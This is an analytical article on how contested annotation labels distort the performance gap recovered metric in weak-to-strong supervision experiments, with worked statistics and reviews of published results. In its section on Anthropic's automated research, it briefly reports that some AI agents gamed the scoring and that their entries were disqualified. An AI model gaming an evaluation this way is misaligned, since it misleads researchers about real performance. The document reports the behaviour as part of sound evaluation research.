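Contested labels can also raise PGR by lowering the ceiling's accuracy. If training on individual annotators' views of ambiguous items lowers the ceiling's accuracy on clear items from 0.95 to 0.92, the gap narrows and PGR rises to 0.68, although the student hasn't improved. The supervisor was also trained on gold labels, so its accuracy may fall too. If the supervisor's accuracy on clear items also fell by three points and the student's stayed the same, PGR would be 0.72.

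Removing the ambiguous items from the test wouldn't correct this, because the damage happened in training. The PGR on clear items alone is 0.15 / 0.22, which is also 0.68.

Contested labels plausibly do such damage. Xie and colleagues trained classifiers on blended photographs with a single label each, and the classifiers lost accuracy on ordinary photographs. There is also some evidence from preference data that the "ceiling", a model trained on human labels, isn't a true upper limit. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on part of a set of human preferences between chat answers and had it label the rest. They then trained larger models on the remaining pairs, using either the small model's labels or the original human ones.

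Models trained on the weak labels did better on average than those trained on the human labels, both on HH-RLHF as a whole and on its harmlessness portion. On the helpfulness portion, they did better only when trained on the labels the small model was most confident about. Keeping just the most confident 30% gave better results than the human labels on all three sets.

One possible reason is that the small model treats similar pairs alike, whereas individual annotators differ. The confident labels probably also exclude many contested pairs, along with pairs that are merely hard. But Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they judged the models by how often a separate reward model preferred their answers to those of a less trained version. They didn't test agreement with gold labels or report PGR, so their results are only indirect evidence about ceilings in weak-to-strong experiments.

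The ceiling also depends on how much training the gold-label model gets besides the labels. In one experiment on the ChatGPT preference data, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chat answers, without showing it which ones people preferred. This extra training also improves models trained on gold labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too. PGR still rose by roughly 10–20%. Keeping the old ceiling would have overstated the rise.

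These effects can cancel out. If the ceiling's accuracy were 0.90 on clear items and 0.70 on ambiguous ones, its overall accuracy would be 0.86 and PGR would be 0.60, the same as if nobody knew the convention and the contested labels had done no harm. An unremarkable PGR is therefore weak evidence that ambiguous items haven't affected the result.

### How coin-flip items add noise

Even when the ambiguous items don't bias PGR, they make it less precise. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which estimates how much a result would typically vary across new sets of the same kind of test items.

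Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models item by item when they take the same test. For each item, let d be 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of d is the difference in accuracy, and with n items its standard error is

SE = √(Var(d) / n)

If only the first model is right on a share x of the items and only the second on a share y, then the difference d between their scores on an item has variance Var(d) = x + y − (x − y)². The paired standard error computed from this variance is smaller than the one for two separate tests whenever the models tend to get the same questions right. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) repeats this point.

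Items on which the models agree add nothing to x or y. If the student and the supervisor both call the politician remark insulting, they are right or wrong together, so the arbitrary gold label doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The remark adds noise only when they answer differently.

Suppose the test in the example where nobody knows the convention has 1,000 items. Suppose also that a stronger model gets right every clear item that a weaker one does, and that the models' answers to ambiguous items are unrelated, so any two models differ on half of them. The student's greater skill then makes it alone right on 12% of the test. The student and supervisor also differ on ambiguous items that make up another 10% of the test, and each is right on half of these by chance. So x is 0.17, y is 0.05, and the standard error of the 12-point difference is 1.4 points. It would be 1.0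 points if the models gave the same answers to the ambiguous items.

PGR depends on two such differences, which share a supervisor and so vary together. A standard approximation deals with this by computing one number for each item, using 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

u = student − (1 − PGR) × supervisor − PGR × ceiling

The standard error of PGR is then about √(Var(u) / n) / G. In the example it is 0.056, but it would be 0.035 if the models agreed on the ambiguous items. These items make up a fifth of the test but account for about 61% of the variance of PGR.

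The 95% confidence interval for the PGR of 0.60 is about ±0.11, so a drop to 0.50 because the ceiling model has learned the convention would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would require about 4,800 items, compared with about 1,800 if the models agreed on the ambiguous ones. A larger test reduces only the noise, so if the ceiling model has learned the convention, the PGR estimate will still converge on 0.50.

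Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't reduce this noise either, because the gold labels stay the same. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's predictions from the noise in the choice of questions, and warns that running the same test repeatedly measures only the first kind. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers exactly, the number right would typically vary by about 5 with a new set of questions, so a lead of 2 means little. Coin-flip gold labels have a similar effect, because if the annotators had happened to side with the student on a few more contested comments, the student would have scored higher in every rerun.

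The standard error can also be too small when test items come in related groups. Miller gives the example of a reading-comprehension test with several questions on each passage, where accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Weak-to-strong experiments can have the same problem. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into separate items that ask whether a given answer is correct, keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Suppose a question has two defensible answers, only one of which is labeled correct. If both answers become items, a student that prefers the other answer gets both items wrong. It would have got both right if the other answer had been labeled correct, so one random choice of label decides both results. If all 200 ambiguous items in the example came in such pairs, the standard error of PGR would rise from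 0.056 to about 0.071.

### Small gaps between supervisor and ceiling

Since the gap is the denominator of PGR, an error in any of the three scores changes PGR more when the gap is small. If the student's accuracy rises by a small amount d, PGR rises by d/gap. The same rise in the ceiling's accuracy lowers PGR by about PGR × d/gap, and the same rise in the supervisor's accuracy lowers it by about (1 − PGR) × d/gap.

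In the AlexNet experiment, the student recovered 4.1 points of the 7.1-point gap, or about 58%. If the ceiling had been one point lower, PGR would have been 4.1 / 6.1, or about 67%. One point is 100 of the 10,000 test images. Miller's formula for the standard error of a single accuracy, √(p(1 − p) / n), gives about half a point for the ceiling, so the choice of images alone would seldom change the ceiling by a full point.

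Knowing ImageNet's labeling conventions could raise the ceiling model's accuracy and so lower performance gap recovered (PGR). Rajeswar and colleagues use ReaL, a relabeling of ImageNet's validation set that allows several labels per image and has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. A typical fifth of the validation set would have about 2,100 more labels than images. If knowing the conventions helped the ceiling model on just 100 images in that fifth, PGR without that help would be 67%. AlexNet may have had the same help. Taking one point off both models would make PGR 5.1 / 7.1, or about 72%.

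PGR was less sensitive to changes in the ceiling for the stronger DINO network because its ceiling was 18.3 points above AlexNet. Lowering that ceiling by one point would raise PGR only from 41.5% to about 44%.

Ambiguity also makes small gaps more likely. If no model has learned the convention, only clear items separate a skilled model from an unskilled one, so the gap shrinks as the share of ambiguous items grows, while the noise increases. If 80% of the items in the example were ambiguous, the expected PGR would still be 0.60, but the gap would be only 5 points. With 1,000 items, the standard error of PGR would be about 0.36, so the 95% range would run from roughly −0.1 to 1.3. The approximation behind that range is unreliable here because the gap is only a little more than twice its own standard error.

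Real experiments have produced much smaller gaps. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score chat answers, on six preference datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, their 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor agreed with 87.97% of the gold labels and their 8-billion-parameter ceiling with 88.05%. The test had 1,222 pairs of answers, so the 0.08-point gap is one pair. A student trained with the confidence loss reached 89.20%, which gives a PGR of 1,537.5%.

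These accuracies are averages over three training runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.48 points for the supervisor and 0.42 for the ceiling. If the runs were independent, that variation alone gives the gap a standard error of about 0.37 points, more than four times the gap itself.

Two of their other results show that such a PGR is a poor measure of the size of an improvement. One student beat its supervisor by 1.71 points and another by 1.72, but their PGRs were 32% and 661.5% because the gaps were 5.31 and 0.26 points. Le and colleagues note that PGR can become extreme when the gap is small, and they also report the plain differences.

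Their data don't show that ambiguity caused these small gaps. They removed pairs whose answers had equal scores, which should have excluded some of the most evenly matched cases, though other close ones could remain. The gaps may also be small because the small model judged nearly as well as the large one.

The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling can also disappear on easy data. EleutherAI left out four datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. On those datasets, the denominator of performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the ceiling's score minus the supervisor's, would have been below 0.001.

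### Values above 1 and below 0

When the ceiling is better than the supervisor, PGR is above 1 if the student beats the ceiling and below 0 if it does worse than the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* says that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1 because the student's error usually lies between the supervisor's and the ceiling's, but the definition allows values outside this range.

Chance can produce either result when many items are ambiguous. In the example with 80% ambiguous items, the ceiling's true score on the whole test is only 2 points higher than the student's. With 1,000 items, the student would score above the ceiling by chance about one time in six and below the supervisor about one time in 14.

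A PGR above 1 can also have a real cause. The student may learn the task better from consistent weak labels than the ceiling does from inconsistent human ones, or it may have had a better training method, as some of Le and colleagues' students did. A PGR below 0 may mean that the student has become worse at clear items, or that it ignores a convention its supervisor knows. In the original example, the supervisor and ceiling know the convention and the student ignores it, so the student must get about 74% of clear items right to match the supervisor's overall accuracy. At 72%, it would be more accurate than its supervisor on clear items but still have a negative PGR.

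Ratios designed for disagreement have the same property. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) uses a recovery rate that measures how much of the difference between groups of annotators a method captures. The rate is 0 for a method that makes the same prediction for every group and 1 for a method that captures all the differences. It is negative when using group information makes the predictions worse, and it can exceed 1 when the method's prediction for annotators in general is poor. The paper therefore uses the rate together with a measure of overall error.

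If the ceiling scores below the supervisor, a student that beats both has a negative PGR, and a student that is worse than both has a PGR above 100%. When Le and colleagues took Qwen models trained on one helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, and tested them on another, Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 59.43%, the ceiling 58.40% and one student 56.82%. They didn't calculate PGR for this test, but the formula would give that student 253%. In another of their transfer tests, from PKU-SafeRLHF to a dataset called RAIL, the supervisor and the ceiling both scored 81.50%, so the denominator is zero and PGR is undefined.

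## Reading published results with ambiguous items in mind

Papers on weak-to-strong training rarely report how many of their test items are ambiguous. To judge whether ambiguity affected a published PGR, a reader has to look for indirect evidence, such as how often a dataset's annotators agreed, and check whether something else explains the number better.

### Results by task in 2023

Burns and colleagues got very different results on their three kinds of task:

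| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | The confidence loss, from a median of about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Bootstrapping |
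| ChatGPT preferences | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the chat answers, by roughly 10–20% |

In bootstrapping, the smallest model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the student. This helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

These numbers are out of date, since later methods have done far better on preference data. But Burns and colleagues left open why plain training worked so much worse on preferences than on language tasks. Ambiguity is an obvious possible cause, because people often disagree about which of two chat answers is better.

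The chess results are a reason to be cautious about attributing a low PGR to ambiguous items. Every puzzle has a best move, yet PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors.

The language datasets don't allow a clean comparison either. Some cover matters people disagree about, such as the sentiment of tweets, everyday social situations and moral judgments. If ambiguity lowers PGR, it should be lower on these datasets than on the science questions. Readers can't check this because Burns and colleagues replaced the datasets' names with numbers in their graphs. They also changed some of the tasks. For example, in a dataset for judging whether one text follows from another, they merged "neutral" with "contradiction". This removes any disagreement between those two labels, but people can still disagree about whether a pair is "neutral" or "entailment", as they do with the woman wearing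 headphones.

### How often people disagree about chat answers

The ChatGPT preference data is proprietary, and Burns and colleagues give no agreement rate for it. The nearest public figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on an earlier model. The labelers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

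An agreement rate of 72.6% isn't enough to determine how many comparisons are ambiguous. Suppose that people either all agree on a pair of answers or split evenly. Two labelers then disagree on half of the split pairs, so about 55% of the pairs must be split. Suppose instead that every pair has a better answer and each labeler independently picks the wrong one 16% of the time. Two labelers would again agree on about 73% of the pairs, even though none would be ambiguous.

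The question researchers ask also affects how often annotators agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time when they judged only helpfulness and 66.53% when they judged only safety. When they had to give one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. A likely reason is that people who agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer can still disagree about how much each quality should count.

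Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the best evidence on how much of the disagreement is legitimate. They obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

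They then examined samples of the diverging pairs by hand to find out why people disagreed. A pair could have several causes, and the most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer takes 356 words to go through the factors to consider, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Neither is a mistake, and which one is better depends on how much the reader wants to read. Other pairs diverged because of formatting, or because the prompt had more than one sensible interpretation. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

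Annotators' written reasons may understate how much style affects their preferences. A language model classified the reasons that annotators wrote for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), and only 5.9% mentioned style. But that category covers only factors outside the dataset's main attributes, so it excludes length and complexity. The instructions also told annotators to focus on substance, so they may have left matters of taste out of their reasons. An experimenter who uses written reasons to find contested pairs should ask about length and format explicitly.

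Diverging pairs, where people have significant preferences in both directions, matter for the weak labels too. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined labels from HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 on pairs where people agreed, 1.34 on diverging pairs, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. A weak supervisor trained the same way would probably be almost as confident about the necklace answers as about a pair with an obvious winner, so its soft labels would give the student little sign that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores, and these were clearly better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones.

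*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that software for finding suspicious labels flagged 3.58% of the pairs in the original HelpSteer dataset and 47.77% of those in SHP, a dataset built from online forums. The paper calls such labels noisy but also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Some of the flagged labels are therefore probably minority opinions rather than mistakes.

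### Why ambiguity probably isn't the main explanation

Disagreement over chat answers is common enough to matter. It is less clear whether it could have lowered PGR to 10%, because items that no model can predict leave PGR unchanged on average.

Careless labeling has the same property. If a share e of the gold labels in a two-way test are random flips, a model with true accuracy p will score

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

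The differences between the supervisor, student and ceiling all shrink by the factor 1 − 2e, which cancels out of the ratio. Careless labels in the training data don't seem to do much harm either. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds that reward models keep their accuracy when some of the training preferences are flipped at random, though they become less confident.

Contested pairs can lower PGR if the ceiling has learned how the labelers tend to settle them and the student hasn't, but this seems unlikely to fully explain a low PGR. Suppose the student recovers half of the gap on clear pairs, as the largest students often did on language tasks, and does no better than its supervisor on contested ones. For PGR to drop from 0.5 to 0.1, four fifths of the ceiling's lead over the supervisor would have to come from contested pairs. The supervisor also trained on gold labels, so the labelers'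 habits would have to be easy enough for the larger ceiling model to learn but mostly too subtle for the supervisor.

The preference result also improved without any change to the labels. When Burns and colleagues combined the extra training on chat text with stopping at the point that scored best on the gold labels, PGR reached roughly 30–40%, which they consider competitive with the other tasks. Part of that gain may come from matching the labelers' habits, but stopping this way typically added only about 5 percentage points by itself on the preference task.

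Differences between public preference datasets also suggest that ambiguity is not the main obstacle. To remove disagreement from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the team had three to five people compare each pair and kept the three judgments closest to one another. They dropped the pair if even those were far apart, because the task might be "overly subjective" or annotators might have missed something. If contested pairs were the main obstacle, students should do better on HelpSteer3 than on Anthropic's older helpfulness data, which had much looser quality controls.

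Le and colleagues found the reverse. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, plain training recovered 32% of the gap on HelpSteer3 and 99% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The student was 1.71 points more accurate than its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and 3.13 points more accurate on the Anthropic data. With Qwen models, the student was 3.06 points less accurate than its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and 0.45 points more accurate on the Anthropic data.

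This comparison isn't decisive, because the datasets differ in other ways. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long on average, many involve code or languages other than English, and the students trained on it had 8,854 training pairs instead of 57,698. But the comparison shows that a low PGR isn't a general feature of preference data. In the Llama experiments, plain training recovered more than half of the gap on five of six preference datasets.

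Several other explanations for the 2023 result seem at least as plausible:

- The preferred answer may not be a *salient* concept to a pretrained model, meaning one that it already represents clearly enough for weak labels to bring out. Burns and colleagues tried the extra training on chat text for this reason, and its success supports the idea.
- The language tasks may have been unusually easy to bring out. The models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining, so the high PGRs on those tasks may be what needs explaining.
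- Many comparisons may be hard without being contested. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that preference models become less accurate when both answers score highly. Two good answers may differ only in a detail that takes expertise to notice, though they may also differ only in taste.
- The ChatGPT data combined several datasets, whose labelers may have followed different rules.

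Le and colleagues' transfer tests suggest how much a change of dataset can matter. They took strong models trained on gold labels from one dataset and tested them on another of the same broad kind. These models scored 5.22 points lower on average than strong models trained on the second dataset's own gold labels. With plain training, replacing the first dataset's gold labels with weak ones lowered scores by a further 1.15 points. The 5.22-point gap reflects differences in prompts and writing style as well as in labeling conventions.

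An experimenter could test the ambiguity explanation directly by computing PGR separately for pairs on which annotators agreed and pairs on which they disagreed. This is possible for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 because Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations.

### What counts as imitating a mistake

In the 2023 experiments, student–supervisor agreement under plain training was consistently high, and often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues separated the items the supervisor got right from those it got wrong, and found that the confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the wrong ones. On a few datasets, the student ended up matching the gold labels more often than it matched its supervisor.

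In this analysis, a "mistake" is any answer that differs from the gold label. So on a contested item like the politician remark, whether the student has imitated a mistake depends on which annotator supplied the gold label.

Suppose a test has 800 clear items and 200 that divide people evenly. The supervisor gets 240 of the clear items wrong and, by chance, differs from the gold label on 100 of the ambiguous ones. The student repeats 72 of the 240 real mistakes, or 30%, and copies the supervisor on every ambiguous item. The usual calculation gives 172 imitated mistakes out of 340, or 51%.

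Suppose a new training method makes the student switch its answer on half of the ambiguous items and changes nothing else. The measured imitation rate falls from 51% to 36%, although the student still repeats the same 72 real mistakes. Its accuracy stays the same, because about 50 ambiguous items that were scored wrong are now scored right, and about 50 that were scored right are now scored wrong.

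Comparing the student's agreement on the supervisor's mistakes with its agreement on the correct answers doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example, the student stops agreeing with the supervisor on 50 "mistakes" and 50 "correct" answers. Because the supervisor has 340 mistakes and 660 correct answers, agreement falls by about 15 percentage points on the mistakes and 8 on the correct answers. The student appears to be rejecting mistakes selectively when it is only disagreeing at random.

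A fall in imitation is better evidence of progress when accuracy rises with it. With the confidence loss, accuracy rose on most of the language datasets, so random switching can't explain the whole fall in imitation. The results don't show how much of the remaining imitation is a real failure. Burns and colleagues saved the supervisor's answers on the test set, so anyone with that data could recalculate the imitation rate using only items known to be clear.

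### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The team split one of the original 22 datasets into two versions and added two new datasets, for a total of 25. They excluded four on which all three models were nearly perfect, and PGR was positive on the remaining 21. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

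The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, and a result at least that good would happen only about one time in 75 if each dataset were a coin flip. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences found no clear benefit (p = 0.135 and 0.079), presumably because the confidence loss did much worse on some of the other datasets. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues had also found little effect at these model sizes, so these results don't contradict the large gain for the biggest students.

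Three of the four excluded datasets came from ETHICS, a collection about moral judgment. Individual moral questions can be clear, even though people argue about ethics more than about most subjects. One kind of question in ETHICS gives a request and an excuse, and the task is to judge whether the excuse is valid. If someone won't water a friend's plants "because they're green", people with very different moral theories will agree that this is a poor excuse.

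The scores also limit how many coin-flip items these datasets can contain. EleutherAI's measure, ROC AUC, depends on how a model ranks positive items against negative ones. Suppose that a share a of the items in each class have arbitrary labels, and that a model ranks every clear item correctly and puts the ambiguous ones in the middle. It will go wrong only when it compares two ambiguous items, and then only half of the time, so its score will be

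AUC = 1 − a²/2

A score above 0.999 therefore requires a to be below about 4.5%, or below about 0.2% if the model confidently puts the ambiguous items at the extremes.

These limits don't apply to items that annotators settled by a consistent rule, because the models could have learned the rule. A small model could also reach such a score by relying on wording that gives away the label. Still, the result shows that a dataset on a controversial subject isn't necessarily full of ambiguous items.

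EleutherAI also tried removing training items whose weak label looked wrong. The team used a simple classifier based on the strong model's internal representations to predict labels, and usually dropped the 10% of items where the prediction differed most from the weak label. These items could include both mistakes and contested cases. Students trained on the remaining data did worse than students trained on the full dataset.

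### Anthropic's automated research

The most striking recent result comes from Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. Wen and colleagues describe a setup with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was choosing the better of two chat answers. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test combined held-out pairs from those datasets with pairs from two separate benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

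The human researchers' best PGR from four existing methods was 0.23. The nine Claude agents that reached 0.97 worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose methods partly by how well the results matched the gold labels. Some agents also gamed the scoring, and Anthropic says it disqualified those entries.

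The team then applied two of the agents' methods to tasks where models judge whether a solution is correct. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, twice what the human researchers had achieved on code. The other method reached 0.75 on math but hurt performance on code. Code either solves the problem or doesn't, so ambiguity doesn't explain the low PGR here either. Wen and colleagues explain that the other method relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker on code than on math.

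They also tried one method with Claude Sonnet 4 on production data about which chat answers are more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78.

Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the strong model's own preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels. This could happen if many of the production pairs were contested, because a model that recognized both answers as reasonable would have only a weak preference. It could also happen if the team asked the model in the wrong way, which they suspect because they had it answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They don't report annotator agreement on the production data, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

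### Five ways to treat an uncertain pair

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. They treat pairs that the models are unsure about in nearly opposite ways:

| Method | PGR | Treatment of uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward confident, consistent answers | 0.93 | Push the student away from 0.5 |
| Estimate a hidden true label | 0.78 | Combine the weak label with the strong model's own view |
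| Drop half of the data | 0.75 | Leave many of them out |
| Train on the confident half first | 0.68 | Add them later, with smaller training steps |
| Smooth labels toward 0.5 | 0.62 | Make the labels less certain if the student learns little from them |

The method with a PGR of 0.93 shows the student each pair of chat answers in both orders. The reward is the consistency of the student's two judgments multiplied by |2p − 1|, where p is the probability the student gives to one of the chat answers. A perfectly consistent student earns 0.2 when p is 0.6 and 0.9 when p is 0.95. If people split 60/40 on the necklace answers, this reward favors a student that ignores the split.

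The method that estimates a hidden label assumes that each pair has one true winner and that the supervisor sometimes reports it wrongly. Suppose the strong model gives the longer necklace answer a 0.6 chance of being the true winner. The supervisor also picks it, and in such cases is right 70% of the time whichever answer is the winner. The combined probability is

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78

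This makes sense if one answer really is better and the two models provide separate evidence about which. If choosing between the answers is a matter of taste, the calculation combines two mild preferences into a stronger one that may not match anyone's views.

The method that drops half of the data scores each pair partly by whether similar pairs have the same weak label. It also favors pairs on which the supervisor is fairly sure but not certain, with a probability of about 0.89 for one answer, so it would tend to drop a contested pair with a weak label of 0.6. The smoothing method keeps every pair but moves the labels toward 0.5 for the 40% of pairs on which the student's loss falls least during training. That may suit a contested pair, but it could also make the label less certain on an easy pair that the student already knew at the start.

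PGR counts only which answer the student favors, not how confident the student is. The scores in the table reflect how each method affected the student's choices across the whole test, and most of that effect may come from clear pairs. PGR therefore can't support a ranking of these treatments, even though confidence is at the top of the table and smoothing is at the bottom.

The methods also differ in many ways besides how they treat uncertainty. For example, the one with the highest PGR in the table averages 16 separately trained students. Results for dropping uncertain items depend heavily on such details. The methods that the human researchers tuned included training only on confident weak labels, and none scored above 0.23. The agents' version, which chose the data to drop differently, reached 0.75. Burns and colleagues had found that keeping only the most confident labels helped when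 the weak labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### How much the HelpSteer annotators agreed

Reported agreement is high for the datasets behind the 0.97, on the usual scale where 1 is perfect. It is 0.890 for HelpSteer3, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.791 for its helpfulness ratings. These figures suggest that most pairs from these datasets are clear, but both teams calculated them after removing disagreement.

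HelpSteer2 began with an agreement of 0.465 between annotators. The team clarified its guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and added two more annotators when the first three differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. It then kept only the three closest ratings, and agreement rose to 0.706. Agreement reached 0.791 after the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which even those ratings were far apart. By the end, the team had excluded about half of the annotations. When Zhang and colleagues used all the annotations to measure agreement on which answer was better, they got 0.389, though this isn't quite the same as agreement on ratings.

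Keeping only the three closest judgments can hide disagreement among annotators. In HelpSteer3, annotators chose a number from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favor the second answer. Suppose five people choose 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2. The closest three are 2, 2 and 1, so the published label favors the second answer, and the two judgments favoring the first are dropped. Whenever five people choose between two answers, at least three will agree, however contested the pair is.

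Many contested pairs must have survived the filtering. Zhang and colleagues found that 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged before filtering, which removed roughly 10% of all pairs. Even if every removed pair was a diverging one, 14 of the 90 pairs left from each original 100 would still diverge, or about 16% of the published dataset. Some of that disagreement will be due to careless annotation.

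A PGR of 0.97 means the student matched the published labels almost as well as a model trained on them. On the contested pairs, those labels show the side that remained after filtering, and the student may have matched them by learning the majority's taste or the annotators' habits, or by luck.

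## Scoring and reporting a student on contested items

A reader of published results can only estimate how much contested items affected a PGR. An experimenter who plans for them can measure the effect, in five steps:

1. Before training, choose the target for ambiguous items and sort the test items into clear, ambiguous and unknown.
2. Report PGR on the clear items alone.
3. Score the ambiguous items separately, with a measure that fits the target.
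4. Report how often the student reproduced, sharpened or overrode the weak label.
5. Recalculate PGR on the whole test with other defensible labels for the ambiguous items, and report how far it moves.

Researchers have scored contested items separately before. Ruiz and colleagues used F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for questions on which annotator agreement was at least 0.667. For the other questions, they compared the models' probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each answer. But they sorted by question, and because annotators often disagreed about intolerance, even a plainly intolerant post counted as contested. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* sorted its digit images individually, by whether all the annotators agreed. A weak-to-strong experiment also has to sort individual items, since the student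 may overrule its supervisor on some but not others.

### Fixing the target and the groups first

Before training, the experimenter should write down the target, the population whose views count, the exact question for annotators, the rule for sorting items and any scoring thresholds, because each choice can raise or lower the student's score.

The main risk is that someone decides after scoring that the student's failures were ambiguous. Suppose that, of 700 clear items, the supervisor gets 504 right, the student 616 and the ceiling 658, for a PGR of 0.73. The experimenter then looks through the student's mistakes and reclassifies as ambiguous 20 items that only the ceiling got right. The ceiling's count falls to 638 and PGR rises to 0.84, although the student hasn't changed. To prevent this, the people who sort the items shouldn't see any model's answers. If an item has to move after scoring,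 the report should give PGR with and without the move.

Sorting takes a lot of annotator time. Annotators in the VariErr study spent a combined 20 minutes or so on each item, and at that pace a 1,000-item test would take about 330 hours. That time is easier to justify if many experiments use the same test set, and reviewing only a random sample takes less.

A team that chooses its target early may choose badly. If it changes its mind after seeing the results, it can report the new score beside the planned one and label each.

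### PGR on the clear items

For the clear group, the report should give PGR along with the number of items, all three accuracies and a confidence interval. Dropping the ambiguous items removes their coin-flip noise but also shrinks the test.

A more serious objection is that the clear items may be the easy ones. Annotators split on hard items as well as ambiguous ones, and if the sorting sets the hard items aside, the test loses many of the items on which a strong student could correct a weak supervisor. Outside checks can keep some hard items in the clear group. Reporting the three accuracies on the unknown items also helps, because if the supervisor does much worse there, the sorting may have left out hard items.

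Measuring PGR only on clear items also doesn't correct for a ceiling that contested training labels have damaged. The experimenter could train a second ceiling model only on clear items and report both results, but this requires another training run and some sorting of the training data.

### Asking which answers are reasonable

How to score the ambiguous group depends partly on whether annotators had to pick one answer (a *forced choice*) or could mark every answer they found reasonable (a *response set*). Guerdan and colleagues describe how people's views turn into forced-choice votes with this equation:

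O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of annotators who hold each view when they think carefully. The matrix E gives the chances that an annotator mistakenly records another view, and F gives the chances that an annotator picks each answer when required to choose one. O is the resulting vote.

Take the earlier example of 100 readers, of whom 30 accept only "insulting", 20 accept only "not insulting" and 50 accept either. Suppose each reader records the wrong view 10% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other two views. The recorded shares are then 30.5%, 22% and 47.5%. If people who recorded "either" pick "insulting" 60% of the time, the vote for "insulting" is

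0.305 + 0.6 × 0.475 = 0.59

Without any slips it would have been 0.60. How people choose between two acceptable answers matters far more, since it can move the vote from about 30% to about 80%. Guerdan and colleagues found much the same in simulations of choosing an AI judge, even when annotators slipped 30% of the time.

They also prove that nobody can recover people's views from forced-choice votes in a case like this, even if no one makes a voting mistake. The vote gives one number, but describing the three groups of readers takes two. Adding an "either is reasonable" option takes fairly little effort and prevents this loss of information. In the simulations, one rating per item with complete options was as useful for picking a judge as three ratings without them.

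When asked to select all the reasonable answers, people tend to pick the first plausible one and give the others little thought, according to survey research that *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty* cites. That paper's 480 annotators therefore answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit separately. For the politician remark, an annotator would say whether it is reasonable to call the remark insulting and, separately, whether it is reasonable to call it not insulting. This takes longer, especially with many classes.

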